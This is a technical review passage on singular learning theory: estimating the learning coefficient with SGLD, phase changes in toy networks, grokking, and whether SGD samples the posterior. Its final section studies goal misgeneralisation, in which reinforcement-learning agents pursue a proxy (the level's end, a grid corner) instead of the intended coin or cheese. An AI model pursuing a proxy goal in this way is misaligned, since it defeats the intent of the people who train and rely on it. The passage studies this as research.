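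### Estimating λ from the loss around a solution

For most networks, nobody can calculate λ by hand, but random sampling can estimate it. Suppose we sample parameters near w* from a Gibbs distribution with inverse temperature b. The normaliser is proportional to b^(−λ) if m = 1, and minus the derivative of its logarithm with respect to b is the average excess loss, so

average excess loss = λ/b.

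The drift load k/(Qν) follows from the same step, and the estimate of k/Q for the two viruses uses the same relation between load and population size. For a statistical model, b = nβ, and multiplying by it gives the estimator

λ̂ = nβ · (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)),

where E is the average over the sampled parameters.

Following Watanabe, Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n. At this value, the average of n · L_n is about n · L_n(w*) + λ · log n, which matches the leading terms of the free energy. With a million samples, nβ is about 72,000.

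Sampling should stay near w*, so they add a spring-like term to the exponent and sample from a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβ · L_n(w) − (γ/2) · |w − w*|²).

A larger γ keeps the samples closer to w*. The sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of data and moves the parameters downhill, with an added pull towards w* and random noise whose size depends on the step size. The steps from an initial period are discarded. The final estimate is nβ times the difference between the average loss over the remaining steps and the loss at w*. One step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

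### Checks against known values

The best test uses deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. Their output is a linear function of the input, but their loss is singular, and Miki Aoyagi has derived λ for them exactly. The estimates of Lau and colleagues agreed with the exact values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. They also agreed when w* was found by training on the same data, as it is in practice.

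The small study *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested the theory on 100 × 100 matrices written as the product of a 100 × r matrix and an r × 100 matrix. Theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r² for these. The fitted curve was about 87r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but is about 13% too low.

For polynomials of degree d, the estimates fell well below the expected d/2, probably because the estimator counted only the coefficients that mattered at the sample size used. High powers of x are close to zero over most of the input interval, so the data barely constrain their coefficients. There were also only 500 samples for degrees of up to 1,000, too few to determine as many as 1,001 coefficients. Lakkapragada instead attributes the low estimates to restricting the inputs to an interval, which would make different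 coefficients give the same function. This cannot be the reason, because two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical.

Even with a perfect sampler, the estimate of λ can converge slowly if m is larger than 1. For the loss a²b², whose λ is 0.5, the estimate would be 0.42 with n = 10⁶ samples and β = 1/log n, because the logarithm in the volume law is not yet negligible.

### From small networks to billions of parameters

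Lau and colleagues also applied the estimator to ResNet18, an image-recognition network, and to transformers, the networks behind current language models. No exact values are available for these networks, so they compared estimates between similar models instead of interpreting single numbers. In ResNet18, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave lower estimates and better accuracy on new images.

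*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes the version for transformers, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that researchers have applied the estimator and related methods to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers.

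At this scale, estimates of λ have to be checked against something other than exact values. Ji and colleagues tested a Pythia model with about a billion parameters on a task of closing nested brackets. They switched off each of the model's 144 components in turn, measured how much the predictions changed, and compared this with an estimate of each component's own λ. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 on this task but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, so the estimate is at best a rough guide to which components matter.

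### Where the estimate is unreliable

The sampler can fail without any visible sign. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares standard SGLD with a version that adapts its step sizes, testing both on individual parts of a transformer during training. The adaptive version gave similar curves over a thirtyfold range of step sizes, whereas standard SGLD could produce plausible but wrong values. A negative estimate is easier to notice. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) explains that it means the sampler found many parameters with a lower loss than w*, so w* is not a minimum.

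The samples may also stray too far from w*. Ji and colleagues found that under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. The loss is then averaged over a wide region where most models no longer behave like the trained one. When the researchers made the pull towards w* strong enough to preserve the predictions, the pull almost entirely determined the samples. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimate approaches the true local coefficient for suitable values of γ, but have not proved which values are suitable.

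A related problem is that there may be no single number to find. If the loss is quadratic with curvature μ_i in direction i, the estimate is

λ̂ = ½ · Σ nβμ_i / (nβμ_i + γ).

A direction adds about ½ to the estimate if nβμ_i is much larger than γ, and almost nothing if it is much smaller. If there were a clear gap between steep and flat directions, the estimate would level off at λ as nβ increased. Ji and colleagues found no such gap in the Pythia model, where the estimate grew roughly fifteenfold as the equivalent of nβ/γ increased a hundredfold. Estimates for large language models therefore depend on the settings, and comparing them means little unless the settings are the same.

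They also measured how much of the estimate came from the loss not being quadratic. This was only about 0.03% within the range where predictions stayed the same. The measured degeneracy in this model therefore consists almost entirely of directions with little or no curvature, and the theory's more complicated singularities contribute almost nothing measurable.

### Assumptions, and what happens at realistic sample sizes

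Watanabe's theorem requires the following conditions:

- The samples are independent and come from one fixed distribution.
- The log-likelihood is real-analytic in the parameters, which means that a power series describes it exactly near every point.
- The parameter space is bounded, and the prior density is positive at the optimum.
- All the best parameters give the same predictions, and the variation in the log-likelihood ratio near them is not too large compared with its average.
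- n grows without limit while the model stays the same.

Real networks and their data do not clearly meet all of these conditions. Many networks use units with a kink at zero, where they are not analytic, and neighbouring words in a text are not independent. Lau and colleagues note that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that the condition on variation holds automatically if the model can represent the true distribution exactly. They consider it unclear whether that condition holds for real data. The local version also requires w* to be at least as degenerate as any equally good solution nearby, because the most degenerate one determines the exponent. The variable n counts samples, not training steps. Cullen and colleagues stress that the theorem compares solutions as the data grow and does not describe how training moves between them on a fixed dataset.

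The condition on n is the most contentious in practice. The prior affects only the bounded term, which stays constant as n grows but can be large, since it depends on the number of parameters. If the prior is made ten times as wide in every direction, and a solution's only degeneracy is unused directions, the prior weight near the solution falls by a factor of 10 in each of its 2λ constrained directions. The free energy rises by 2λ · log 10 = λ · log 100, so the volume term becomes λ · log(100n), the same value it would have with 100 times as much data. In the example with Δλ = 5 and ΔL = 0.01, this moves the crossover from 4,170 to about 6,700 samples.

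This change preserves the ranking of solutions with equal loss, because the penalty is proportional to λ, but other constants can alter that ranking. If Δλ = 0.5 and ΔL = 0.001, the crossover is again at 4,170. If the broad solution also has 150 times as much prior weight near it, an advantage of 5 in free energy, the crossover moves to about 9,600. If the accurate solution has this advantage instead, it is more probable at every n. The constants can therefore determine which solution is more probable when Δλ is small, and they always do when Δλ and ΔL are both zero.

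Lau and colleagues still give two reasons to focus on λ. First, the exponent in the volume law matters more than the constant in front as ε shrinks. This reason is stronger when Δλ · log n is large compared with the difference in constants. With Δλ = 5 and 10,000 samples, the volume term Δλ · log n is 46, and a difference of 5 in the constants shifts the crossover by less than 15%. Second, λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters, whereas the volume at a fixed ε does not. This makes λ a better description of a solution, but the constants still affect the posterior odds.

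The constants can also be included by computing the free energy exactly. For a region U, it equals minus the logarithm of the region's prior weight plus the average of n · L_n(w) at inverse temperature β, integrated over β from 0 to 1. Estimating this integral requires samples at many temperatures, and the result is only as accurate as the sampler. The formula with λ · log n requires only one temperature, but its predictions for particular networks can be trusted only where the differences in λ are large.

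## Small neural networks that change solution during training

Watanabe's formula describes how the posterior shifts between solutions as the number of samples grows. Training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead keeps the dataset fixed and moves the parameters downhill in many small steps, estimating the slope of the loss at each step from a random batch of samples. Researchers need experiments to find out whether SGD also trades loss against volume, and the most informative ones use networks small enough for them to list the competing solutions.

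### Polygons in a toy model of superposition

A network stores features in superposition when it represents more of them than it has dimensions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that compresses six features into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six. In each sample, one feature has a value between 0 and 1 and the others are zero. The loss is the average squared error. The network has 18 parameters, because each feature has a two-dimensional vector and a bias, a number added to its output before the network replaces negative outputs with zero.

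In the good solutions, the arrows form regular polygons. A square reconstructs four features perfectly and ignores the other two. An ignored feature adds 1/3 to the loss on average whenever it is on, so the square's loss is 2/6 × 1/3 ≈ 0.111. A pentagon or a hexagon stores more features, but they interfere with one another.

| Solution | Loss | λ | Prior term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 3.6 |
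| Pentagon, sixth bias positive | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

For these three solutions, λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. Rotating the hexagon does not change the loss, which leaves 17 directions and λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth feature's bias can have any negative value, and its arrow can have any direction and any sufficiently small length. These three extra free directions lower λ to 7. If the sixth bias is positive, only one value of it minimizes the loss, and the arrow must have zero length, so λ is 8.5 again.

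The pentagon therefore has more volume and the hexagon a lower loss. λ and the loss alone would put the crossover at about 445 samples. But the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, which penalises the hexagon's longer arrows and moves the predicted crossover to 601. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior on ten datasets at each sample size, it switched from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 samples. The formula works well here when the constants are included. Below a sample size of 400, they could not reliably classify the posterior samples.

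The training experiments used 1,000 samples and started near a square, so that the network would pass through solutions with a high loss. Fewer than ten of the 30 runs changed solution. In those runs the loss stayed level, dropped suddenly and levelled off again, and the estimated λ jumped up at each drop. Another 400 runs, started from samples of the posterior for 100 data points, also had plateaus at the losses of known solutions.

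Chen and colleagues propose that every such jump in training has a "Bayesian antecedent", meaning that at some sample size the posterior jumps between the same two solutions. They list eight kinds of jump. For six, the free-energy curves of the two solutions cross. The other two are inconclusive because they are jumps between variants of the square, at sample sizes so small that slight changes in λ or the constants decide whether the curves cross.

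However, no training run went from a pentagon to a hexagon, which is the posterior's main jump, although the same formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times as probable at the 1,000 samples used. Some runs did move from the plain pentagon to the one with a positive sixth bias. At 1,000 samples, the formula makes this solution about 30 times less probable than the plain pentagon, and it becomes the more probable of the two only at about 1,600 samples. This move is still consistent with the hypothesis, which requires only that the two probabilities cross at some sample size. The hypothesis can therefore hold even when training and the posterior favour different solutions on the same data.

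The evidence for the squares is also weaker than the evidence for the pentagons and hexagon. The loss is not analytic at the squares, so one of Watanabe's conditions fails, and Chen and colleagues had to estimate λ by sampling. Their estimates were negative for the most degenerate squares, which they attribute to sampler settings.

### Grokking in modular arithmetic

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and performing well on new data. The standard example is addition modulo p, where a network receives two whole numbers below p and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. The network trains on part of the addition table. It typically soon gets every training example right but fails on the rest of the table, where its accuracy rises sharply much later.

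Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising solution with a lower one. Both solutions have almost no training loss, so the difference in their Bayesian free energy comes mainly from the volume term.

Their measurements support the direction of the move. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units that square their input, for p = 53, from 100 random starting points. Their estimate of λ, computed only from training data, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums climbed. The total curvature of the loss followed the same course until the end of grokking. Curvature then rose again while λ kept falling, so λ measured something that curvature alone did not.

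The formulas of Cullen and colleagues do not establish which solution has the lower λ. For a network of this size, they give the memorising solution a λ between 2,783 and 27,136. The general formula for the generalising solution, ½K(3p − 1) for K hidden units, gives 80,896. The generalising solution would certainly have the lower λ if it used at most 35 distinct units, might have it with 36 to 343, and would not with more. Cullen and colleagues allow that the solution may use fewer units than the network has, and call the general formula a reference value. But they also found that the final λ grew in proportion to the width of the network, and concluded that wide networks are not small ones with spare units.

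The two values are also hard to compare because the memorising formula holds the input weights fixed and counts only the output weights. Letting the input weights vary could raise the memorising value. The claim that grokking lowers λ therefore depends on the estimated curves.

A falling λ also does not show that volume caused the move. The runs used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, so a generalising solution with smaller weights has a lower total loss. Gradient descent could move towards it for that reason alone.

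Lakkapragada tested whether free energy predicts how long grokking takes. He trained 500 networks on 40% of the table for addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. He hypothesized that the delay grows exponentially with the drop in free energy. The fitted slope had the predicted sign, but the fit explained little of the variation. The chemical law that inspired the hypothesis relates waiting times to the barrier between two states, and Lakkapragada leaves measuring barriers to future work. When he repeated the test with 60 toy models of superposition, the sign of the slope depended on how he detected the jumps, and he called the result inconclusive.

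A low λ does not necessarily mean that a model generalises. In a side experiment in the same study, a wide network that memorised sine-wave data had a lower estimated λ than a simple model built from sine waves. These were two different models, so the result does not contradict the curves of Cullen and colleagues, but it shows that a memorising network can have a large volume of parameters that fit the data almost equally well.

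### Choosing between two bracket rules

If training follows the free energy, changing λ should change which solution it finds. Wang and Murfet tested this on small transformers that classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data contained no strings such as `())(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. Two rules therefore fit the training data perfectly, one that checks the nesting and one that only compares the counts. The excluded strings distinguish the two rules, because only the counting rule accepts them.

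Wang and Murfet estimated how λ for each rule would change if a training string were given more weight. They then generated two kinds of extra strings. The "almost nested" strings are valid except for two surplus closing brackets at the end, as in `(()())))`, and should raise λ for the nesting rule. The "almost equal" strings have two surplus brackets of either kind and should raise λ for the counting rule. Both rules reject all these strings, so neither gains an advantage in accuracy.

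They trained 100 new networks on each version of the data and scored them on the excluded strings. A network that checks nesting scores 1 and one that counts scores 0.

| Training data | What happened to λ | Mean score on the excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | Rose for the nesting rule, barely changed for the counting rule | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | Fell for both, much more for the nesting rule | 0.497 |

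With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. λ had changed as intended, and the choice of rule followed.

The "almost equal" strings also shifted training in the intended direction, but they did so by making the nesting rule simpler, although they were designed to make the counting rule more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, breaks down for changes this large. The outcome still agrees with the theory, because the gap between the two values of λ moved towards nesting.

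This is the best evidence so far that λ can help to choose between solutions in a trained network, but it is indirect because new strings also change the slope of the loss at every step of training. A string that nests perfectly until the last two brackets is easy to reject by counting, so one might expect more counting even without considering the posterior. Wang and Murfet describe the link between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis, which their results support but do not prove.

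### Stages in small language models

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimated λ during the training of small transformer language models and, as Cullen and colleagues summarise it, related changes in the curve to the appearance of new linguistic abilities. Wang and Murfet retrained a two-layer model of the same design, with about 3 million parameters, and intervened on one of these abilities, which is carried out by an induction circuit. The circuit finds the previous occurrence of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again.

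They gave the parts of the text most closely tied to this circuit zero, one, two or four times their normal weight, training four models at each weight. The circuit hardly formed at zero weight and formed earlier at higher weights. At four times the normal weight, models often had three induction heads, the components that do the copying, while normally trained models had one or two. The method identified the right text, but almost any theory of learning predicts that a model will not acquire a skill when training stops rewarding it. The bracket experiment is a harder test because training rewarded both rules equally.

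### Is gradient descent a Bayesian sampler?

Langevin dynamics, the basis of the estimator of λ, samples the posterior if it runs for long enough. It adds equally strong noise in every direction. SGD resembles it because random batches also add noise, and *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that the two would match if the batch noise were equally strong in every direction and did not vary across parameter space.

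Near a minimum, suppose the loss has curvature μ in some direction and the batch gradient has variance C in that direction. With a small step size η, SGD settles into a distribution with variance ηC/(2μ) in that direction, while the posterior's variance is 1/(nμ). The two variances can agree in every direction only if C is the same in every direction.

For a model that can represent the true distribution, C is close to μ/B near the optimum, where B is the batch size. The cloud then has variance η/(2B) whatever the curvature. With a step size of 0.005 and batches of 20, its standard deviation is 0.011. The posterior from 1,000 samples has a standard deviation of 0.032 where the curvature is 1 and 0.0032 where it is 100. The SGD cloud is therefore narrower than the posterior in the flat directions, which are the ones that lower λ, and wider in the steep ones.

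In the pentagon, while the sixth feature's bias is negative and its arrow short, its output is zero for every sample and its arrow doesn't affect the other outputs. The gradient for these three parameters is therefore exactly zero, and so is its noise. A posterior sampler can move freely in the three directions that give the pentagon its extra volume, but SGD does not move along them. This may be one reason no pentagon turned into a hexagon in training. Chen and colleagues suggest others, such as a high barrier between the two solutions or a very low chance of crossing at each step.

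Uneven noise can also break detailed balance, the condition that made the stationary distribution in evolution easy to find. For a bowl-shaped loss, detailed balance holds only if the noise is strongest and weakest along the bowl's axes, or is equal in all directions. Otherwise the parameters keep circulating, and the long-run distribution is not an exponential of the loss. One-way mutation also breaks detailed balance among genotypes.

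Even a perfect sampler needs time to cross from one solution to another. At n = 1,000, a Langevin sampler crosses a barrier that is 0.01 higher in loss about e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times less often than it would if the loss were flat. At n = 2,000, the factor is about 485 million. Training runs end long before such a process would reach equilibrium, just as populations may never cross a deep fitness valley.

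*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, is often cited for the opposing view. It shows that SGD with a constant step size moves to an optimum and then fluctuates around it, and that with well-chosen settings the distribution of these fluctuations approximates the posterior. The analysis covers only the neighbourhood of one optimum, so it does not establish how often SGD ends up near one solution rather than another.

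Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) address that question in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, the largest direct comparison. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment on tasks such as classifying images or film reviews. They stopped each run once the network got every training example right, and recorded how it labelled a fixed set of test examples. Then they compared how often SGD produced each labelling with its Bayesian probability, which is the share of networks that give that labelling among randomly drawn networks that fit the training data.

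The two probabilities agreed closely across several network types and variants of SGD. The Bayesian probabilities of different labellings varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD nearly always found labellings from the tiny group with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise mainly because good solutions occupy far more parameter space than poor ones, and that any special properties of SGD are secondary. Settings such as the batch size had smaller but measurable effects.

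This result is only limited evidence about the polygons. Every labelling in the comparison fits the training data perfectly, so the experiment tests the effect of volume but not the trade-off between volume and loss. The Bayesian probabilities came from an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and another group, which sampled the posterior of networks of ordinary width, found larger differences between the posterior and SGD. The labellings also differed so much in volume that even a poor sampler would have tended to find the same ones. Small departures from Bayesian sampling matter more in the toy model, where the free energies of pentagon and hexagon differ by only 7.4 at 1,000 samples.

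The polygon runs are not a fair test of how often each polygon appears either, since Chen and colleagues deliberately started them near a square or from the posterior for 100 data points. A fair test would start many runs at random and compare each polygon's frequency with its posterior probability for the same dataset.

### Plateaus at saddles

A fall in loss accompanied by a rise in complexity does not by itself show that training samples anything. Levine describes a model in which it happens without any randomness. A deep linear network learns to reproduce a matrix, which we can break down into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed that for two layers and suitable starting weights, the learned strength a of each mode follows

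τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. A mode that starts at a tiny value a₀ is half learned after a time of about (τ/2s) · log(s/a₀), so strong modes come first.

Suppose two modes have strengths 2 and 1, both start at 10⁻⁶, and τ = 1. The first is half learned at t ≈ 3.6 and the second at t ≈ 6.9. The squared error falls from 5 to 1, stays there for a while, and then falls to 0. At each drop the network's matrix gains one rank, so specifying it takes more numbers. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern of opposing staircases, but here the order comes entirely from how fast each mode grows.

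The plateaus in this model lie at saddles, points where the slope is zero but some directions still lead downhill. The resemblance to the polygons is close, because the toy model of superposition reduces to a problem with one best solution and a series of saddles leading down to it when its nonlinearity is removed and its features differ in importance. Researchers have also proved that some nonlinear networks move from saddle to saddle as they learn.

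λ is undefined at a saddle because some nearby parameters always have a lower loss, and their volume does not shrink to zero as ε does. The estimator still returns a number there, but it can be negative.

In 2026 Levine posed the problem of finding the right replacement to use for deep linear networks, and proving or refuting that it rises from one saddle to the next as the loss falls. He offered one candidate, the two-sided exponent. It measures how fast volume shrinks with ε, where the volume is that of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below.

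The smallest example is evidence against this candidate. A network with two weights, a and b, learns the number 1 with loss ½(1 − ab)². The loss has a saddle at a = b = 0. Near the saddle, the loss differs from its value there by about |ab|, and the volume where |ab| is at most ε shrinks in proportion to ε · log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the solutions, where ab = 1, the exponent is ½, so the candidate falls as the loss falls.

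Larger networks have the same problem. Near any saddle there is a patch of parameters with higher loss and a patch with lower loss, and every straight line between the two patches passes through the saddle's loss. Because the loss changes at a limited rate, each line stays within ε of the saddle's loss for a length at least proportional to ε. The volume of parameters within ε of that loss therefore cannot shrink faster than ε does, so the exponent is at most 1 at every saddle, however many modes the network has learned.

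The λ of a narrower network with k hidden units, measured at its best fit, does increase with k. For 10 × 10 matrices whose modes all differ in strength, it is 9.5 for k = 1, 18 for k = 2 and 25.5 for k = 3. But the narrower network has a minimum where the full network has a saddle, so this λ gives the posterior weight of a solution in a different model. Levine's problem requires a measure of the full network, at a point that its training passes through and leaves.

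## A reinforcement learning agent that seeks the corner before the cheese

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by rewarding what its actions achieve. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy can earn nearly full reward in training by pursuing something that merely coincides with the reward, and then keep pursuing it competently when the two no longer coincide. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The best-known example comes from a 2022 paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the end. The explanation they mainly suggested was that training favours simple policies. The learning coefficient λ provides a way to measure simplicity, and Elliott and colleagues have tested it on an agent of this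 kind.

### Regret in place of loss

A trajectory is the record of one episode, from the first situation to the last action. Its return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A policy's regret G is the best achievable average return minus the policy's own average return.

Unlike the usual loss, regret does not come from a probability, so Bayes's rule alone gives no posterior over policies. Elliott and colleagues therefore borrow a principle from control theory that makes probability proportional to exp(−cost). With regret as the cost, the posterior over parameters w after n trajectories is proportional to

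prior(w) · exp(−n · G_n(w)),

where G_n is an estimate of the regret from those trajectories. This step is a choice, and it leaves the scale open. Paying 10 points for success instead of 1 multiplies every regret by 10, which has the same effect as ten times as much data.

Estimating G_n takes care because the agent generates its own data. Each trajectory reflects the policy that produced it, but the posterior requires a score for every possible policy. The solution is to weight each trajectory by its probability under the candidate policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. If the old policy moved left with probability 0.5 and the candidate does so with probability 0.9, two steps to the left get a weight of (0.9/0.5)² = 3.24. The environment's probabilities cancel from the ratio, so they can be unknown. The weighted average has the right expected value for every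 candidate.

The main theorem also requires that no possible trajectory has negative regret, measured against the best average return from its starting point. This holds if actions have predictable results and the model contains an optimal policy, but it can fail when outcomes are random. For example, if an agent's best option is to bet on a fair coin that pays 1 or 0, its optimal average return is 0.5, and a winning trajectory has a regret of −0.5. The condition matters because regret averages zero at an optimal policy. If it is also never negative, every trajectory has exactly zero regret, and the noise in G_n disappears there.

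Under this condition, the free energy of a small region around an optimal policy w* is

F_n = n · G_n(w*) + λ · log n + smaller terms.

For a policy that is only locally optimal, the theorem needs a separate bound on the noise, which must be checked case by case. The crossover formula is the same as for loss, with the difference in regret replacing ΔL.

### The grid and the phases

The test environment is a 13 × 13 grid with a wall around the edge, which leaves 11 × 11 open cells. A mouse starts in one cell and a piece of cheese lies in another, giving 121 × 120 = 14,520 possible states. The mouse moves one cell at a time and earns a reward of γ^(T−1) if it reaches the cheese after T steps. The discount rate γ, here between 0.97 and 0.99, makes shorter paths worth more.

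The mixing weight α is the probability that the cheese is placed in a random cell rather than in the top-left corner. At α = 0, the cheese is always in the corner, and the agent learns to go there even if the cheese is later placed elsewhere. At α = 1, the corner has no special role.

Elliott and colleagues trained an image-recognition style of network with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. Each training step used 9,600 copies of the grid in parallel. They ran 14 or 15 random seeds for each combination of four values of α (0.4 to 0.7) and three values of γ. The policy typically stayed nearly constant for a long time, changed quickly, and settled again. They distinguish these phases:

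- **Phase 1:** the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. It drifts to the corner and wastes moves by bumping into the top and left edges.
- **Phase 2a:** it takes a shortest path to the corner and ignores the cheese.
- **Phase 2b:** it takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if the cheese lies on one.
- **Phase 3:** it takes a shortest path to the cheese.

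Counting paths on the grid gives the return of an exact version of each policy. A mouse that ignores the cheese passes through 10 of the 120 other cells on average, so it finds randomly placed cheese one time in 12. In phase 2b, it finds the cheese whenever the cheese is directly above it, directly to its left, or both above and to the left, which happens 7 times in 24.

| Phase | Return, cheese in corner | Return, cheese at random | Regret at α = 0.6 | Estimated local λ |
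|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.073 | 0.51 | 28.4 ± 5.7 |
| 2a | 0.836 | 0.075 | 0.48 | – |
| 2b | 0.836 | 0.260 | 0.37 | 126.2 ± 47.0 |
| 3 | 0.836 | 0.882 | 0 | 328.7 ± 85.2 |

The returns are for γ = 0.98. The values of λ are means and standard deviations over 25 seeds at α = 0.6, and 23 of those runs passed through phases 1, 2b and 3. The estimate of λ jumped at each change of phase as the regret fell, the same opposing pattern that Chen and colleagues saw in the toy model of superposition.

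Elliott and colleagues compared how much the estimate of λ rose per unit of regret removed at the two transitions. The ratios differed by far more than chance would explain, so the estimate isn't a linear function of regret. It could still be a curved one, in which case it would just mirror the regret.

### How α should change the timing

A corner-seeking mouse loses nothing when the cheese is in the corner, so its regret is exactly proportional to α. At γ = 0.98, the regret of phase 2b is 0.62α. If λ does not change with α, the crossover to phase 3 comes at

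n*/log n* = Δλ / (0.62α) ≈ 202.5 / (0.62α).

Halving α doubles the right-hand side, and the logarithm makes n* slightly more than double, from about 4,570 trajectories at α = 0.6 to about 9,990 at α = 0.3. Lowering α from 0.7 to 0.4, the tested range, should delay the move to phase 3 by a factor of about 1.9.

The absolute numbers don't predict when the crossover happens in training. A crossover at 4,570 trajectories would come before the end of the first training step, but the agent in the example run was still seeking the corner after about 2,000 steps, or at least 19 million trajectories. Because the scale of the reward is arbitrary, the posterior's trajectory counts can't be compared directly with those in training, so only the proportions can be tested.

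The published results don't show whether the proportions hold. Elliott and colleagues plot when runs enter phase 3 for each α and γ, but they don't fit a curve to those times or test the inverse relation. Confirming that relation would also be weak evidence for the free energy account. Only randomly placed cheese trains the agent to leave the corner, and its share of the training signal is α, so an ordinary account of gradient descent would also predict slower learning at low α.

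They do fit the earlier transition, from phase 1 to phase 2b. With h = 1/(1 − γ), the number of training steps is close to

−180 + 688α + 15.1h,

and the fit is never more than 9.1% off. At α = 0.5, this gives about 670 steps for γ = 0.97, 920 for γ = 0.98 and 1,670 for γ = 0.99. The direction for γ agrees with the formula. When γ is close to 1, bumping into walls costs little, so phase 1 has less extra regret and should last longer.

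The fitted effect of α is the opposite of the predicted one. At γ = 0.98, moving from phase 1 to 2b cuts the regret by 0.068 when the cheese is in the corner and by 0.187 when its position is random. A higher α therefore increases the gain and should make the transition happen earlier. Elliott and colleagues expected this too, but in their fit the transition happens 24% later at α = 0.7 than at α = 0.4.

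One explanation is that the mouse must first learn to stop bumping into walls, as in phase 2a. This step gains 0.068 when the cheese is in the corner but only 0.002 when the cheese is placed randomly, so the average gain falls by almost half between α = 0.4 and α = 0.7. If this step is the slow part of the transition, the delay comes from the order in which the network learns. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, comparing the regret and λ of the two endpoints would not show what sets the timing.

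### Does the posterior stop at the corner?

For phase 2b to be the most probable at some n, its free energy must be lower than that of both phase 1 and phase 3. Divided by log n, the free energy is x · G + λ, with x = n/log n. At α = 0.6, phases 1 and 3 tie at x ≈ 586, where both have a value of about 329 and phase 2b has a value of about 345. Phase 1 is the most probable below x ≈ 586 and phase 3 is the most probable above it, so a learner that followed the posterior would go straight from wandering up and left to finding the cheese. In training, the agent instead spent a long time in phase 2b.

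This result is sensitive to the estimates. If the λ of phase 2b were below about 110 instead of 126, the posterior would stop there for a while. The smaller terms in the free energy could also matter. With these estimates, the formula lets phase 2b appear only when α is below about 0.37. In the experiments, phase 2b usually appeared at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, and training skipped it in some runs at α = 0.7. At γ = 0.99, it never appeared for α = 0.6 or 0.7. The formula therefore correctly predicts that raising α or γ makes phase 2b less likely, but its threshold is too low.

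Elliott and colleagues suggest that an agent may fail to reach the optimal policy because a Bayesian learner with that amount of data would prefer a simpler one. Their numbers for this grid do not support that explanation of the long plateau at the corner. The plateau may instead reflect slow learning, as in deep linear networks, which pass through plateaus without any randomness. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis of Chen and colleagues survives because the free energies of successive phases cross, though in the wrong order.

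### What the estimates of λ measure

The estimator is the one used for ordinary networks, with regret in place of loss and nβ set to 1,000. Dividing an estimate by nβ gives the average extra regret of the sampled policies. For phase 3 this is about 0.33, which is nearly as high as the corner-seeker's regret of 0.37, and the best possible return is only 0.86. The sampler was therefore exploring mostly policies that no longer solve the task. Ji and colleagues found the same problem in a language model.

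Regret also has a ceiling, because a return cannot fall below zero. At this setting, the estimate cannot exceed about 350 in phase 1, 490 in phase 2b or 860 in phase 3. The measured values are 8%, 26% and 38% of these limits, so the ceiling alone does not produce the staircase. But a policy that earns more can lose more return when the sampler disturbs it, which raises the estimate with each phase. Repeating the measurement at several values of nβ would show how much of the rise is a property of the solution.

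In every run, the estimate drifted downwards during phase 3 although the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as gradient descent finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. Their interpretation fits the theory that the posterior favours a lower λ among solutions with equal regret. Shrinking weights did not cause the drift, since the overall size of the weights kept rising.

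The estimate could also fall simply because the agent has become more certain of its moves, as the rising weights suggest. The network turns scores for the four moves into probabilities, and a wrong move whose score is z below the right move's has a probability of roughly e^(−z). As training widens this gap, the policy barely changes, but the curvature of the regret shrinks in proportion to e^(−z). Flatter directions add less to the estimate. At these settings, a direction with a curvature of 0.2 contributes half its full value.

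A more basic question is whether phases 1 and 2b are minima, since λ is defined only at a minimum. Suppose the cheese is one cell to the right of a phase 2b mouse, which never moves right. Giving that move a small probability p earns the reward with probability p, which lowers the regret. If the network could adjust its policy in this state separately, a better policy would always be nearby, and phase 2b would not be a minimum. This isn't a proof, because real networks share parameters between states, but the long plateau doesn't prove that phase 2b is a minimum either. Elliott and colleagues do not check the noise condition that the theorem requires for such points.

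A smaller difficulty is that the optimal policy gives wrong moves a probability of exactly zero, which a network with finite weights can only approach. The network's units also have a kink at zero, which violates the theorem's condition that the model be analytic.

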